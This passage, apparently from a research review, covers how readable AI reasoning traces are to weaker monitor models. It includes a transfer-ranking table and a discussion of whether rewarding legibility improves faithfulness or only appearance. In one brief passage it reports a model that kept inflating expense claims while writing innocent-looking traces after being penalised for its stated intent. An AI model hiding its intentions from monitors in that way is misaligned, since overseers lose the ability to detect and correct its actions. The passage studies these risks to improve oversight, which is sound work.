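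| Model | Accuracy | Shortness | First-order transfer | Second-order transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 | 10 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 | 2 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer. Their evidence is stronger for length than for accuracy. First-order transfer had a correlation of 0.68 with trace length but only −0.39 with accuracy, and Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are both accurate and near the top for transfer. The short traces of GPT-OSS-120B and Magistral-Small seem to leave out steps that a weak model needs.

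The ranking stayed broadly similar after the researchers adjusted for length, so length was not the whole explanation. The ranking also changed little when they used only openings in which the right answer had not yet appeared.

Weak models judged whether complete traces were correct, to test whether transfer matters for monitoring. In mathematics, they raised fewer false alarms on traces from models with high transfer scores. For planted errors, the correlation between transfer and precision (the share of flagged traces that were wrong) was 0.90, or 0.84 after adjusting for length. On the logic puzzles, higher transfer went with fewer false alarms but not with more errors caught. On the science questions, the link disappeared after adjusting for length, probably because the weak models lacked the necessary facts.

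These correlations are across about a dozen models, and no people took part. They don't show that training a model for higher transfer would make it easier to monitor. Roytburg and colleagues mention separate work that trained models for transfer and improved their abilities, but that work did not report the effect on legibility.

### Appearance and faithfulness

The main objection to rewarding readable traces is that the reward may improve how a trace looks more than how truthful it is. This danger is smaller in genetic programming, where a readability objective may favour a less accurate program but can't make the program's text differ from what runs. A reader can still draw the wrong conclusion from the program, and *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) warns of fluent formulas with wrong biochemistry.

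A language model's text can fail to reflect its internal computation. The clearest example is the model that kept inflating expense claims after the penalty led it to write innocent traces.

One reply is that the effect of training pressure depends on what it targets. The expense-claims penalty targeted the model's stated intention, so hiding it earned more reward. A language-consistency reward depends only on which language each word belongs to. A model can state a bad intention in English as easily as in a mixture of English and Chinese, so the reward gives it no direct reason to hide anything. Indirect effects are still possible, and DeepSeek-AI's test did not measure faithfulness.

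Another reply is to reward traces that are useful to a reader, rather than ones that look clear. Transfer utility, which measures how well a weaker model can use the trace, is harder to satisfy by style alone, because a weak model can't finish a calculation from polished but empty text. But a textbook solution would score well even if the strong model had found its answer in some other way. The reward therefore encourages traces that contain a good argument, whether or not the model used it.

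Developers can also reward the final summary instead of the reasoning trace. DeepSeek-AI judged helpfulness only on the summary that users see, to limit interference with the reasoning, though its safety reward covered the whole response, including the trace. Training only the summary avoids direct pressure on the trace, but the same model writes both, so habits learned in one may spread to the other.

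Parekh and Goyal's reward against inert text also led a separate judge to rate more traces as faithful, which is a little evidence that a reward can improve more than appearance. But a judge that only reads traces can't detect when one leaves out a reason for the answer. Stronger evidence would come from tasks in which the researcher controls what determines the answer, such as questions with planted hints, and compares how often models trained with and without the reward report what determined their answers.
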